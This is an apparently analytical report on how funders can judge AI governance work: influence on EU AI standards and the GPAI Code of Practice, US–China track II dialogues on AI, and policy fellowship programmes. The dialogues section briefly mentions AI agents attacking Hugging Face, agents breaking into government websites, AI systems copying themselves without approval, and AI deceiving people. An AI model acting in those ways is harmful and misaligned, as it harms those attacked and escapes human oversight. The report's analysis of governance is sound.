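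The evidence on patents is better because money depends on them. A company can charge royalties on a patent that phone makers can't avoid using, and negotiators often look at how many of these "essential" patents each company has declared. *3G Cellular Standards and Patents* (David Goodman and Robert Myers, 2005) reported an expert review of 732 families of declared patents, which judged only 157 of them (21%) to be essential or probably essential. *Just-in-Time Patents and the Development of Standards* (Byeongwoo Kang and Rudi Bekkers, 2015) found that companies applied for patents of low technical merit just before standards meetings, then sent the inventors to negotiate the technology into the standard. So a contribution's acceptance into a standard may not show that it was worth much.

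Civil-society groups don't earn royalties, but a funder who rewarded them for the number of comments they submit would probably get more comments but not better standards (a case of Goodhart's law, which a later section covers). It would be safer to ask a group, before drafting starts, which four or five clauses it most wants to change and how, and then to check those clauses when drafting ends.

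### Tracing a clause through closed drafts

Claims of influence on standards can be difficult to check because, under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies taking part in the work. This seems to rule out showing drafts to a funder in private, as advocates in Washington can. However, CEN and CENELEC's copyright policy lets contributors keep using their own contributions, as long as this doesn't harm the use of the joint work. A group can therefore probably show its funder what it proposed, but not how the committee responded.

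Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about this secrecy. The Commission replied that it didn't hold the minutes or the experts' affiliations, and that it would have to refuse access to preparatory documents to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had ordered access to finished harmonised standards but had not decided whether the public may see minutes and lists of participants. In November she asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If minutes became public, evaluators could check many more claims.

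For now, evaluators can compare the enquiry draft with the final standard, much as they would two versions of a bill. ETUC's early work is easier to check because the Commission's draft and final requests and ETUC's comments are all public.

None of these comparisons would reveal a weak clause that a group had blocked before it reached a draft. Suppose a company's expert proposes that providers may skip a test if the customer agrees, and a consumer group's expert persuades the meeting to reject the idea. This may be the most useful thing the group does all year, but the group can't easily publicise it, because CEN and CENELEC ask experts in their code of conduct not to reveal who the other participants were when they use information from outside the official minutes. The group can still record the episode in its impact log and, with the person's consent, give the evaluator alone the name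 of someone from another organisation who was in the room. A sceptical evaluator would ask that person whether anyone else had supported the clause, since many bad proposals would fail anyway.

### A case with public drafts

The drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is much easier to follow than that of JTC 21's standards. The Code, which is not a harmonised standard, sets out how companies that build models such as those behind ChatGPT can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office wrote it, with comments from roughly a thousand participants. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. Anyone can therefore trace a measure, such as outside testing of the models that pose the greatest risks, from the first draft to the final text.

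| Version | What it asked for before release |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Independent expert testing, described in general terms |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Independent outside assessment of systemic risks, including tests of the model, with exemptions |
| Final text, July 2025 | Independent outside tests of the model, with exemptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe and for companies that search but find no qualified tester |

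The measure became more precise but narrower. In March, outsiders would have assessed the risks as a whole, whereas by July they only had to test the model. The idea of outside testing lasted from the first draft to the last, but the drafts don't show who kept it in or who narrowed it, and the Commission didn't publish most participants' comments. Groups that posted their own comments have a stronger claim to influence than those that didn't, but many of them asked for the same thing.

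Later guidance can also change what a clause means in practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the Code's commitment on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk. It focuses on the measure that needed the most clarification, under which companies divide up oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and it adds a detailed checklist. Someone who influenced that checklist could affect what companies do without changing the Code's text.

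By early August 2025 about 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty, and the large Chinese developers had not signed. An evaluator should consider the signatures alongside the drafts, because a weaker clause may attract more signatures. Signing also doesn't show that a company keeps its promises (a later section covers ratings of companies' behaviour).

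### From a reference in EU law to less harm

The European standards are years late. In 2022 they were planned for about the start of 2025. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their scope, level of detail and how they fitted together. A year later it had still not published a reference to any of them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the delay was one reason EU lawmakers postponed the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties will apply from those dates whether or not the standards are finished.

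The Commission announced the first reference on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, and following it gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). The Commission has also requested standards on other duties, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

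A reference is the firmest of the seven indicators because it is public, dated and has legal force, but it is slow. JTC 21's came more than five years after the committee began work, and The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that European standards take six years on average, which the Commission hopes to cut to four. A two-year grant would end long before a reference appeared. The indicator also doesn't measure the harm done by delay. A group that argues for months over a stronger clause may improve the standard but also postpone it, though there is no public evidence that civil society caused JTC 21's delays.

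Influence on an international standard doesn't necessarily carry over into EU law. SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes how an organisation should manage its use and development of AI. The Commission concluded that the standard was unsuitable for Article 17 because it treats risk differently and its management system has a different aim. Improving a clause in ISO/IEC 42001 would have had no effect on Article 17 unless JTC 21 took up the same idea.

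ISO/IEC 42001 does better on use by companies. Auditors certify organisations against it, and Anthropic, for example, announced its certificate in January 2025. EN 18286 is too new for a fair count of its users, and most companies have no legal duty to meet until December 2027. A standard's existence is weak evidence that companies use it. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cited a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and reported that companies are unsure which ones to follow.

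Even wide use doesn't show that a standard reduces harm. A management system certificate shows that a company has certain procedures, but a company can follow them and still release a dangerous product. Careful companies are also more likely to seek certificates, so certified companies might have fewer accidents than others even if the standard had no effect. A better test would compare companies' incident rates before and after they adopted the standard, using similar companies that adopted it later as a comparison group.

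Standards committees may be unable to fix some harms. Galvagna (2023) argued in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies seem to lack the expertise and legitimacy to decide what fundamental rights require, so an expert could win every argument in a committee and still leave people poorly protected. The law a standard supports can also change. In 2026 EU lawmakers took machinery out of the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the Commission has until August 2028 to put AI safeguards into the separate rules on machinery. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* gives the example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake never engages. Until the new safeguards are in place, the forklift's manufacturer may choose to follow a standard written for the AI Act, but the Act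 no longer directly requires the protections the standard covers.

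## What can be observed of a private dialogue between rival countries?

Unlike a standards committee, which may meet in private but still publishes a standard, a private dialogue between rival countries may publish nothing, because people speak more freely when nobody will quote them. Funders pay for such dialogues on AI largely because the United States and China have had little official contact about the risks of AI. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, pointed out that more than two years had passed since the last official talks on AI, in May 2024.

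### How ideas get from the room to a government

Diplomats call official negotiations track I. *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023) reviews the evidence on unofficial ones for the United States Institute of Peace. It uses "track 1.5" for talks that officials join in a quasi-official capacity, and "track II" for talks among academics, journalists and other experts. A typical workshop has 15 to 20 participants and an impartial facilitator. Organisers look for people who hold no office but have access to officials, such as former officials and scientists who advise ministers.

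Many dialogues follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The psychologist Nadim Rouhana helped to run workshops for high-ranking Israelis and Palestinians before their governments would talk to each other. Rouhana (2000), in *Interactive Conflict Resolution*, explained that these meetings were confidential but not secret, and that participants were responsible for getting clearance from their own side and reporting back to policymakers. Organisers of dialogues about AI have a further reason for care, because participants might spread dangerous technical knowledge or disclose a capability by accident, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warned in *Topics for Track IIs*.

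Researchers call the passage of ideas from a dialogue to officials "transfer". Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, found that organisers of Israeli–Palestinian dialogues used five methods to reach insiders: sending them recommendations, choosing participants with influence or expertise, involving foreigners for leverage, giving the group an advisory role, and lobbying. Most preferred to choose the right participants and leave the transfer to them. But one Israeli organisation took the results of its dialogue on the future of Jerusalem to the American mediators before and during the Camp David negotiations, and the mediators tested some of the ideas in the talks.

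An evaluator can check this kind of transfer by asking the mediators, who have less reason than the organisers to exaggerate it. But a dialogue can achieve this transfer and still leave the conflict unchanged. Camp David, for example, ended without an agreement.

### What peace researchers have measured

Changes in participants' attitudes are the easiest thing to measure. Fisher and colleagues concluded that trust and empathy usually increase, but that studies disagree about how long the gains last. In some, participants reverted after they went home, especially if the conflict continued. A questionnaire on the last afternoon of a meeting therefore probably records attitudes at their warmest, and it would be better to ask again six months later. Few researchers have run controlled trials.

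Changing 20 people's minds matters to a funder only if it affects a government. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist, ran workshops for influential Israelis and Palestinians for many years to make both sides readier to negotiate. In 1995 he argued that the workshops had helped prepare the way for the 1993 Oslo Accord by training people who later negotiated, producing ideas and improving the political climate.

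Rouhana had worked with Kelman but was more cautious. He found no evidence that the many unofficial meetings had themselves pushed Israel to negotiate with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Israel had strategic reasons to negotiate, including the continuing confrontation with the Palestinians, the PLO's weakness after the Gulf War and the fall of the Soviet Union. Rouhana thought the meetings might have built a group of supporters the government could rely on once it wanted to talk. He also warned that people who run dialogues tend to overestimate their effect.

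The Oslo talks are a clearer case. They began as unofficial meetings, sponsored by Norway, between Israeli academics and people linked to the PLO, and became the official negotiation, so the link between the two is easy to trace. But dialogues rarely become official negotiations, and a funder who expects this will almost always be disappointed.

Çuhadar and Dayton also looked at ordinary cases, listing 79 Israeli–Palestinian projects between 1992 and 2004 and questioning the people who ran them. About half the projects brought together elites or professionals to produce a concrete result, such as a proposal for negotiators. The organisers disagreed about what makes transfer work. One believed in inviting only elites, another preferred technical experts with political connections, and a third wanted journalists. None of these beliefs had been tested, and most organisers showed little interest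 in how officials actually make decisions.

Later work suggests that access to officials isn't enough. In a comparison of four Israeli–Palestinian dialogues, Çuhadar found that transfer suffered when ideas reached the officials of only one side, however well connected the participants were. Fisher and colleagues describe an "autonomy dilemma", in which participants close to a government have more influence but think less critically. A funder who scores a dialogue by how close its participants are to government may therefore reward one that only repeats official positions.

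Most of the evidence on transfer, meaning whether ideas from a dialogue reach official policy, still comes from single cases. Peter Jones, who wrote the textbook *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, considers evaluation particularly difficult for the field. *Best Practices in the Measurement and Evaluation of Track Two Dialogues* proposes taking repeated snapshots of a dialogue and comparing them over time. This should show whether the participants are making progress with each other, but it can't show whether ministers are paying attention to the dialogue.

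### Three dialogues about AI

Outsiders can learn different things about each of the best-known AI dialogues.

| Dialogue | Who takes part | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | Senior AI scientists from China and the West | Dates, joint statements and who signed them |
| Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University | American and Chinese experts on AI and national security | A shared glossary, articles and public events |
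| National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and China-U.S. Green Fund | Former officials, academics and people from industry | A joint text with a list of delegates |

The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, runs IDAIS. Scientists met near Oxford in October 2023, in Beijing in March 2024, in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025. In Beijing they agreed on red lines that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice they asked governments to prepare jointly for AI emergencies and to support research on verifying safety claims, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). The Shanghai meeting was about AI systems that deceive people, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. Open Philanthropy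 recommended two grants to the forum totalling $1,167,513, but its public grant page does not include a measure of success.

Accounts differ even on basic facts such as where the first meeting took place. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* puts it at Bletchley Park, where the British government held its AI summit two weeks later. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, puts it at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, which fits the organisers' name for the meeting, "IDAIS-Oxford". An evaluator who relied on Noema might think the scientists met at the government's summit.

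The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held their AI dialogue since October 2019 (Xu, 2025, *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*). Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) names the funders, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, and reports regular meetings in neutral countries. The two teams found early on that they lacked shared definitions of AI terms. They wrote a glossary together and published it in August 2024 (Brookings, 2025).

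The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations holds a dialogue on the digital economy as a whole. The eighth meeting, in Beijing in October 2025, was off the record, but the committee's *Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the delegates and the topics, which included AI, semiconductors and proposals for more communication between the two governments. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described a meeting of well-connected experts from another series, held at the same time as the official talks in Geneva in May 2024.

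### What the public signs are worth

Famous participants show that a dialogue can attract famous people, but not that it reaches officials. Geoffrey Hinton, who has taken part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), has a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award but holds no government post. Yoshua Bengio, another participant, chairs an international scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned, so he can reach officials with or without IDAIS. For each participant, a funder should ask which officials they briefed after the meeting and whether they could have done so without it.

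The signatories may also have agreed with each other before the meeting. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. At least four of the 19 people ITU lists for the first IDAIS statement had already signed it, including Bengio and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Their signatures in October are therefore weak evidence that the meeting changed their minds. Nearly half of the organisers Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed worried about this in their own dialogues, and called it the "usual suspects" problem.

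IDAIS could easily measure how much agreement a meeting produces. Before the meeting, each participant could privately mark which of a dozen draft clauses they would sign. If 18 of 20 would already sign the clause on red lines, the agreement existed before the meeting. If only nine would, and all 20 sign it three days later, 11 participants became willing to sign during the meeting.

How often participants return is easier to see. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists the statements that each scientist signed. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, signed those from Oxford, Beijing and Venice, and Hinton signed the last two of these. People who keep coming back probably find the talks useful, and trust takes time to build. But a dialogue where everyone returns may never hear from anyone new. A falling rate could even be a sign of success, if a participant stops coming because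 she has joined her government's negotiating team. Global Brief's *The Future of Track Two Diplomacy* (2015) mentions the transfer of people as one way track II influences official diplomacy.

Joint texts are better evidence when they are specific. Almost anyone could endorse "international cooperation on safety", but to write a glossary, both teams have to agree on what a word means or record that they can't. ITU's report cites the IDAIS statements from Ditchley and Beijing, so its writers knew of them, but the citation doesn't show that anyone in Washington or Beijing acted on them.

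Funders often look for a dialogue's wording in later official documents. In November 2024, after experts had spent years discussing military AI, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had published much the same policy for its own weapons in 2022, and that policy is enough to explain why it agreed. China's agreement is harder to explain, because it had made no such public commitment before. A dated memo from a Chinese participant to the foreign ministry would help to show whether the dialogue played a part, but an outsider is unlikely ever to see one.

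The best sign of a useful dialogue would be participants using their contacts in a crisis, but this is also the hardest sign to observe. If two participants had phoned each other during an AI incident and calmed their governments down, both would have good reason to keep quiet about it. A year without such calls might mean that nothing went wrong, or that nobody trusted the contact enough to use it. Official lines can also go unused in a crisis. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

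### Did unofficial talks lead to the September 2026 channel?

On 25 September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day. Several groups had recommended closer contact of this kind, so any of them might claim to have contributed.

Some facts support their case. The National Committee's delegates had discussed more communication between the governments 11 months earlier. In January 2026 Zhao Hai, an expert at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, publicly called for official AI talks to resume, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Xiao Qian, who leads the Chinese side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, argued for practical cooperation on 3 September, three weeks before the announcement. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)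 reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the new channel at a National Committee meeting in November.

None of this is strong evidence. Experts who want contact between governments nearly always call for it, so they would probably have done so even if no one was listening. Suppose an evaluator starts with a 0.3 probability that the unofficial talks contributed, and puts the chance of seeing such articles at 0.9 if the talks contributed and 0.8 if they didn't. By the formula used in process tracing, the articles raise her estimate only to about 0.33. Bessent's choice of venue adds little, because the National Committee has long been a natural place for a speech about China.

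There are also other good explanations. Bessent credited Trump, for example. The two governments had held official AI talks in 2024, so the idea was not new, and Trump and Xi had already agreed in Beijing in May to restart them, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). In July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which gave both governments an obvious reason to want warnings. In September the two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI during their consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

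The July attack doesn't rule out a contribution from the dialogue, however. Fisher and colleagues discuss the political scientist David Capie's work on dialogues in Southeast Asia. He argues that ideas are most likely to pass from a dialogue to decision-makers when events send them looking for new ones. If he is right, an evaluator should ask whom officials consulted in August, after the attack.

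The topics overlap as well. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons as possible subjects, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. IDAIS's 2024 red lines covered much of this, but so would almost any list of AI risks by the autumn of 2026.

The official wording is slight evidence against the Brookings–Tsinghua claim. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' passages on the agreement, and neither mentions unofficial talks. The American text refers to "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese text to AI, because Trump dislikes the usual term. A shared glossary evidently didn't lead the two governments to use the same name for the subject, though no glossary could have changed Trump's preference.

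Stronger evidence would be a track II memo, dated before the summit, whose specific design for the channel reappears in the agreement. It would also be good evidence if a participant had joined either country's negotiating team, or if an official, asked how the channel came about, named a dialogue without being prompted. Ideas from such talks tend to fail if they reach only one government, so the evaluator would want evidence from both capitals. No public evidence of this kind seems to have appeared by mid-November 2026. The unofficial talks may have helped, but outsiders cannot yet show that they did.

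The channel also isn't yet much of an achievement for a dialogue to claim. On 17 November the next round of talks was still pending, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. But this delay gives dialogues a chance to produce better evidence of their influence. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that an autonomous agent breaking into either country's websites might trigger a warning, while Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm. A dialogue that agrees on a detailed threshold now could lodge a dated copy with its funder. If the governments later adopted the same unusual threshold, that would be much stronger evidence of influence than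 if the dialogue had only made a general call for cooperation.

### What Pugwash's records showed later

Pugwash, a series of conferences that began in 1957, brought together Soviet and Western scientists to discuss nuclear weapons. It shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with one of its founders, Joseph Rotblat. The prize is good evidence of Pugwash's reputation, but historians have had to look in government records for evidence of its influence.

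In 1962, for example, the United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory to detect underground nuclear tests, but the Soviet Union suspected they would be used for spying. That September, at a Pugwash meeting in London, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic instruments that would record earthquakes and explosions without foreign inspectors living nearby. In December the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered President Kennedy a few such stations in a private letter. The letter is now public, so anyone can compare its date and contents with the scientists' proposal.

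The idea reached the top of the Soviet government within three months, but it never made it into a treaty because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections would still be needed. The treaty they signed in August 1963 left out underground tests, so it needed no stations and contained no trace of the London proposal. A funder who had seen only the letter might have expected the proposal to succeed.

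In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista used Soviet archives and interviews to argue that such contacts influenced Soviet decisions on testing and missile defence. His book appeared 37 years after the London meeting and eight years after the Soviet collapse, which opened many of the files. Chinese and American records about AI may never become as fully available. Organisers of dialogues can partly make up for this by keeping their agendas, successive drafts and notes on which officials they briefed, and depositing them under seal for, say, 20 years. This would cost little and would keep the discussions confidential while the participants were still in their jobs.

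## Do fellowships and training programmes change who works on AI policy?

Anyone can usually find out on LinkedIn where a training programme's alumni work, so programmes tend to publish the share who have jobs in the field. To know what a programme changed, a funder also needs to know where those people would be working if it had turned them down, which is much harder to find out.

### What the programmes offer

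| Programme | What participants do | Recent size |
|---|---|---|
| Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) | Three months of supervised research in London or Washington | 81 fellows in 2025 |
| Horizon Fellowship | Up to two years in a federal agency, congressional office or think tank | 35 fellows in 2026 |
| TechCongress | Technologists advise a congressional office or committee | 15 fellows placed in January 2026 |
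| Congressional fellowships of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) | Scientists work in a congressional office | 36 fellows, by one participant's count |
| MATS | Research with a mentor, on policy and governance as well as technical safety | About 120 fellows in summer 2026 |
| BlueDot Impact | Short online courses on AI safety and governance | Thousands of graduates since 2022 |

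According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields. The Horizon Institute for Public Service claims a "100% placement rate" in its job advert *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, and says that a large majority of alumni stay in policy and public service. TechCongress says that more than two-thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector. But only 30 of the 123 fellows (24%) in its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections* became full-time congressional staff. Both figures can be right, because the public sector is much larger than Congress.

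Few programmes publish costs that a funder could use. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, but that also paid for its researchers and a new London office, so dividing it by 81 fellows would overstate the cost per fellow. Its Washington fellows receive $21,000 for three months, according to AI Safety Tracker's *GovAI DC Summer Fellowship 2026*. Horizon has paid fellows $110,000 a year and junior fellows $75,000, plus $15,000 towards health care, according to Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). A two-year placement at the higher stipend comes to $220,000 before staff and training costs.

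### What each indicator measures

Application numbers mostly reflect how well known a programme is and how easy it is to apply. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025, up from 9,700 the year before, but it also ran three cohorts instead of two, and some people may have applied more than once. It took 81 fellows, an acceptance rate of about 0.45%. MATS (2026) reported about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places, or 5.5%. The twelvefold difference in acceptance rates doesn't measure how much better GovAI's fellows are. A very low acceptance rate should make an evaluator more cautious about crediting the programme with its fellows' careers, because people who can beat that much competition are likely to have had other ways into the field.

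Satisfaction surveys usually produce high scores. Sixteen people finished GovAI's part-time Policy Program in 2025, and 90% of those who answered the survey would strongly recommend it. But participants can enjoy a course that has no effect on their careers.

The first job after a programme is better evidence, unless the programme supplies the job. Horizon's 100% placement rate shows that it finds hosts for all its fellows. That takes skill, but the placements are an output of the programme, and the outcome is what fellows do after their stipends end.

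A job held two or more years after a fellowship is stronger evidence of its effect than an earlier one, because by then temporary posts and grants have mostly run out. Even so, job titles don't show everything a fellowship achieves. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine-learning researcher formerly at NASA, spent 2023–24 in Senator Mark Kelly's office on an AAAS fellowship. *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) describes her work on a bill for a national campaign to teach consumers about AI, which Kelly and the Republican Mike Rounds introduced in July 2024. She now advises Oregon State University's libraries on AI. An evaluator counting people in AI policy would probably leave her out, though one counting people in the public sector might include her because the university is public.

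Seniority matters too, since one alumna who runs a committee's staff may have more influence than ten junior researchers. GovAI names places where its alumni have gone, such as Google DeepMind and the US Senate, but not how senior they are. It recently built its first full database of alumni careers, so it could start to publish their seniority. It would also have to say whether a job at an AI company counts as a success. GovAI includes Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the places where its graduates have found influential roles, but a funder who thinks those companies are moving too fast might not count those jobs as successes.

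### Why placement rates overstate the effect

Programmes look for people who already care about AI policy and are good at getting jobs. Many of them would have entered the field anyway, so a high placement rate may show only that the programme chose well. MATS found that 30% of its alumni would have taken part without a stipend. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, argued in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without a programme. She may be right, though someone willing to work unpaid might still have needed the programme's mentoring.

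She proposes comparing fellows with applicants whom the programme only just rejected. Selection is imprecise, so people just above and just below the cutoff should be similar. As evidence, she cites one senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers. The changes in rating had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two who did best had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

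In an invented example, a programme spends $6 million on 100 fellows, and two years later 60 of them work in AI policy. So do 45 of 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place. The programme has therefore added about 15 people to the field.

| Whom the funder counts | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone trained | 100 | $60,000 |
| Fellows in AI policy two years later | 60 | $100,000 |
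| Fellows beyond the near-miss rate | 15 | $400,000 |

The last figure depends on the near-misses being as able and motivated as the fellows. Otherwise, some of the 15-point gap would have existed without the programme. The evaluator must also find out what happened to nearly everyone in both groups. Searching LinkedIn is better than a survey for this, because rejected applicants have little reason to reply.

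Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed selection also assumes that rejection itself has no effect. In *The Matthew effect in science funding* (2018), Thijs Bol and two colleagues compared young Dutch researchers just above and just below the cutoff for a grant. The winners received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years, partly because the losers applied for fewer grants. If rejection discourages fellowship applicants in the same way, the comparison will overstate the fellowship's benefit. It can also understate the benefit if, for example, half the near-misses join another fellowship, because it then partly measures the first programme against its rivals.

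The $400,000 also leaves out useful work fellows do during the programme. The omission matters little for a short course but a lot for two years in a Senate office.

### The small-sample problem

Even with 100 people in each group, chance could account for much of the gap. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 29 percentage points. The cost of each additional person could therefore be anywhere from about $210,000 to more than $4 million. With 16 people in each group, the interval would run from 19 points worse than the near-misses to 49 points better, which tells a funder almost nothing.

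To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 15 percentage points, an evaluator needs about 170 people in each group. GovAI could reach that with a little over two years of fellows at its 2025 size, but smaller programmes would have to pool their data. With enough applicants, the evaluator could also use a regression discontinuity design, which plots later careers against application scores. A steady rise would mean that stronger applicants do better, while a sudden jump at the admission cutoff would suggest that the programme itself had helped.

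The comparison is also least informative about the best fellows. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good, which runs short AI safety courses, replied to Thomas-Walters that perhaps three people in a class of 15 account for most of the class's impact, and that none of the three is ever close to the cutoff. Thomas-Walters answered that such people are also the most likely to succeed without a course. Neither had data on this. A near-miss study can help a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, but it is weaker evidence on whether the programme should exist.

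### What AI programmes have measured

Thomas-Walters looked at 17 programmes, including Horizon, MATS and BlueDot but not GovAI, TechCongress or AAAS. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, said 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, without defining such roles or saying how many graduates it had counted. Talos, a fellowship in European AI policy, gave its numbers (58 of 83 alumni, or 70%), but only in an appeal for donations.

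MATS has come closest to a counterfactual estimate, by asking its alumni. In a survey of its early cohorts, 78% said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. This combined figure is hard to interpret, because "possibly" could mean a one-in-ten chance. Some alumni also said that MATS had brought their publication forward, 10% by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

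72 alumni answered that survey, a response rate of 46%. Longterm Wiki reports that 78% of them were working on AI alignment, including 29% who worked independently rather than for an employer. The share among all alumni would be about 36% if none of those who didn't reply were in the field, and about 90% if all of them were. The true share is probably closer to 78% than to either extreme, but a funder can't tell from the survey how close.

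A 2025 survey of MATS alumni drew 123 replies. According to an unsigned analysis of the survey, the results are an upper bound because successful alumni are more likely to answer. The analysis is also inconsistent, since its table puts between 83% and 100% of each cohort's respondents at AI safety organisations, while its summary gives 50% to 80% or more. It doesn't separate the policy and governance tracks from the technical ones, so it shows little about whether MATS changes who works on AI policy.

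Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied to the audit that the programme's main aim is to get strong people into AI safety sooner. That is a reasonable aim, and an evaluator can test it with the near-miss comparison by recording when each person started work in the field. In the invented example, if the 45 fellows who would have entered anyway each did so six months earlier, the programme would have added about 22 years of work that a headcount after two years would miss.

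Kidd was less keen on choosing fellows by lottery, although a lottery would give the clearest answer. MATS's mentors are volunteers who want the strongest candidates. Results also take six to 18 months to appear, which he thinks is too long when advanced AI may be a few years away. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her comparison needs no lottery, because programmes already hold past applicants' scores. Programmes would need the applicants' consent or another lawful basis to use those scores for research. ML4Good responded to the audit by publishing its own impact assessment, with a response rate and a full cost per outcome, and said it would aim to compare its next cohort with rejected applicants.

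### What a study of similar fellowships found

Researchers have made this comparison for fellowships outside AI. Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025), in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, studied four American programmes that place people in government, including the federal Presidential Management Fellows. They used public professional profiles to follow 2,141 fellows and finalists for up to nine years after they applied. The finalists had reached the last stage of selection but had not received an offer or a placement. To allow for differences that existed before the fellowship, they compared how much each group's employment changed over time (difference-in-differences).

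In the year after the programme, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap narrowed but was still statistically significant eight years after the fellowship began. But 57% of the finalists also went on to work in government. A programme that reported only how many of its fellows had worked in government would therefore have taken credit for many who would have done so without it.

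If the invented programme had an effect of 30 points, it would add 30 people at $200,000 each. But an evaluator shouldn't simply borrow the 30-point effect, because fellows in the study worked inside government and some agencies could hire them directly afterwards. The Horizon and TechCongress fellowships are more like this than GovAI's three months of research are. Openings may also be scarcer in future. In an interview with Harvard Kennedy School, Elizabeth Linos discussed how the dismantling of the Presidential Management Fellows programme might hinder government recruitment.

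### Displaced candidates and too few jobs

A fellowship that gets a job for someone who would otherwise have left the field adds little to the field if an equally good candidate would have taken that job instead. In the invented example, if ten of the 15 additional people displaced equally good candidates who then left AI policy, the field would grow by only five people, at $1.2 million each.

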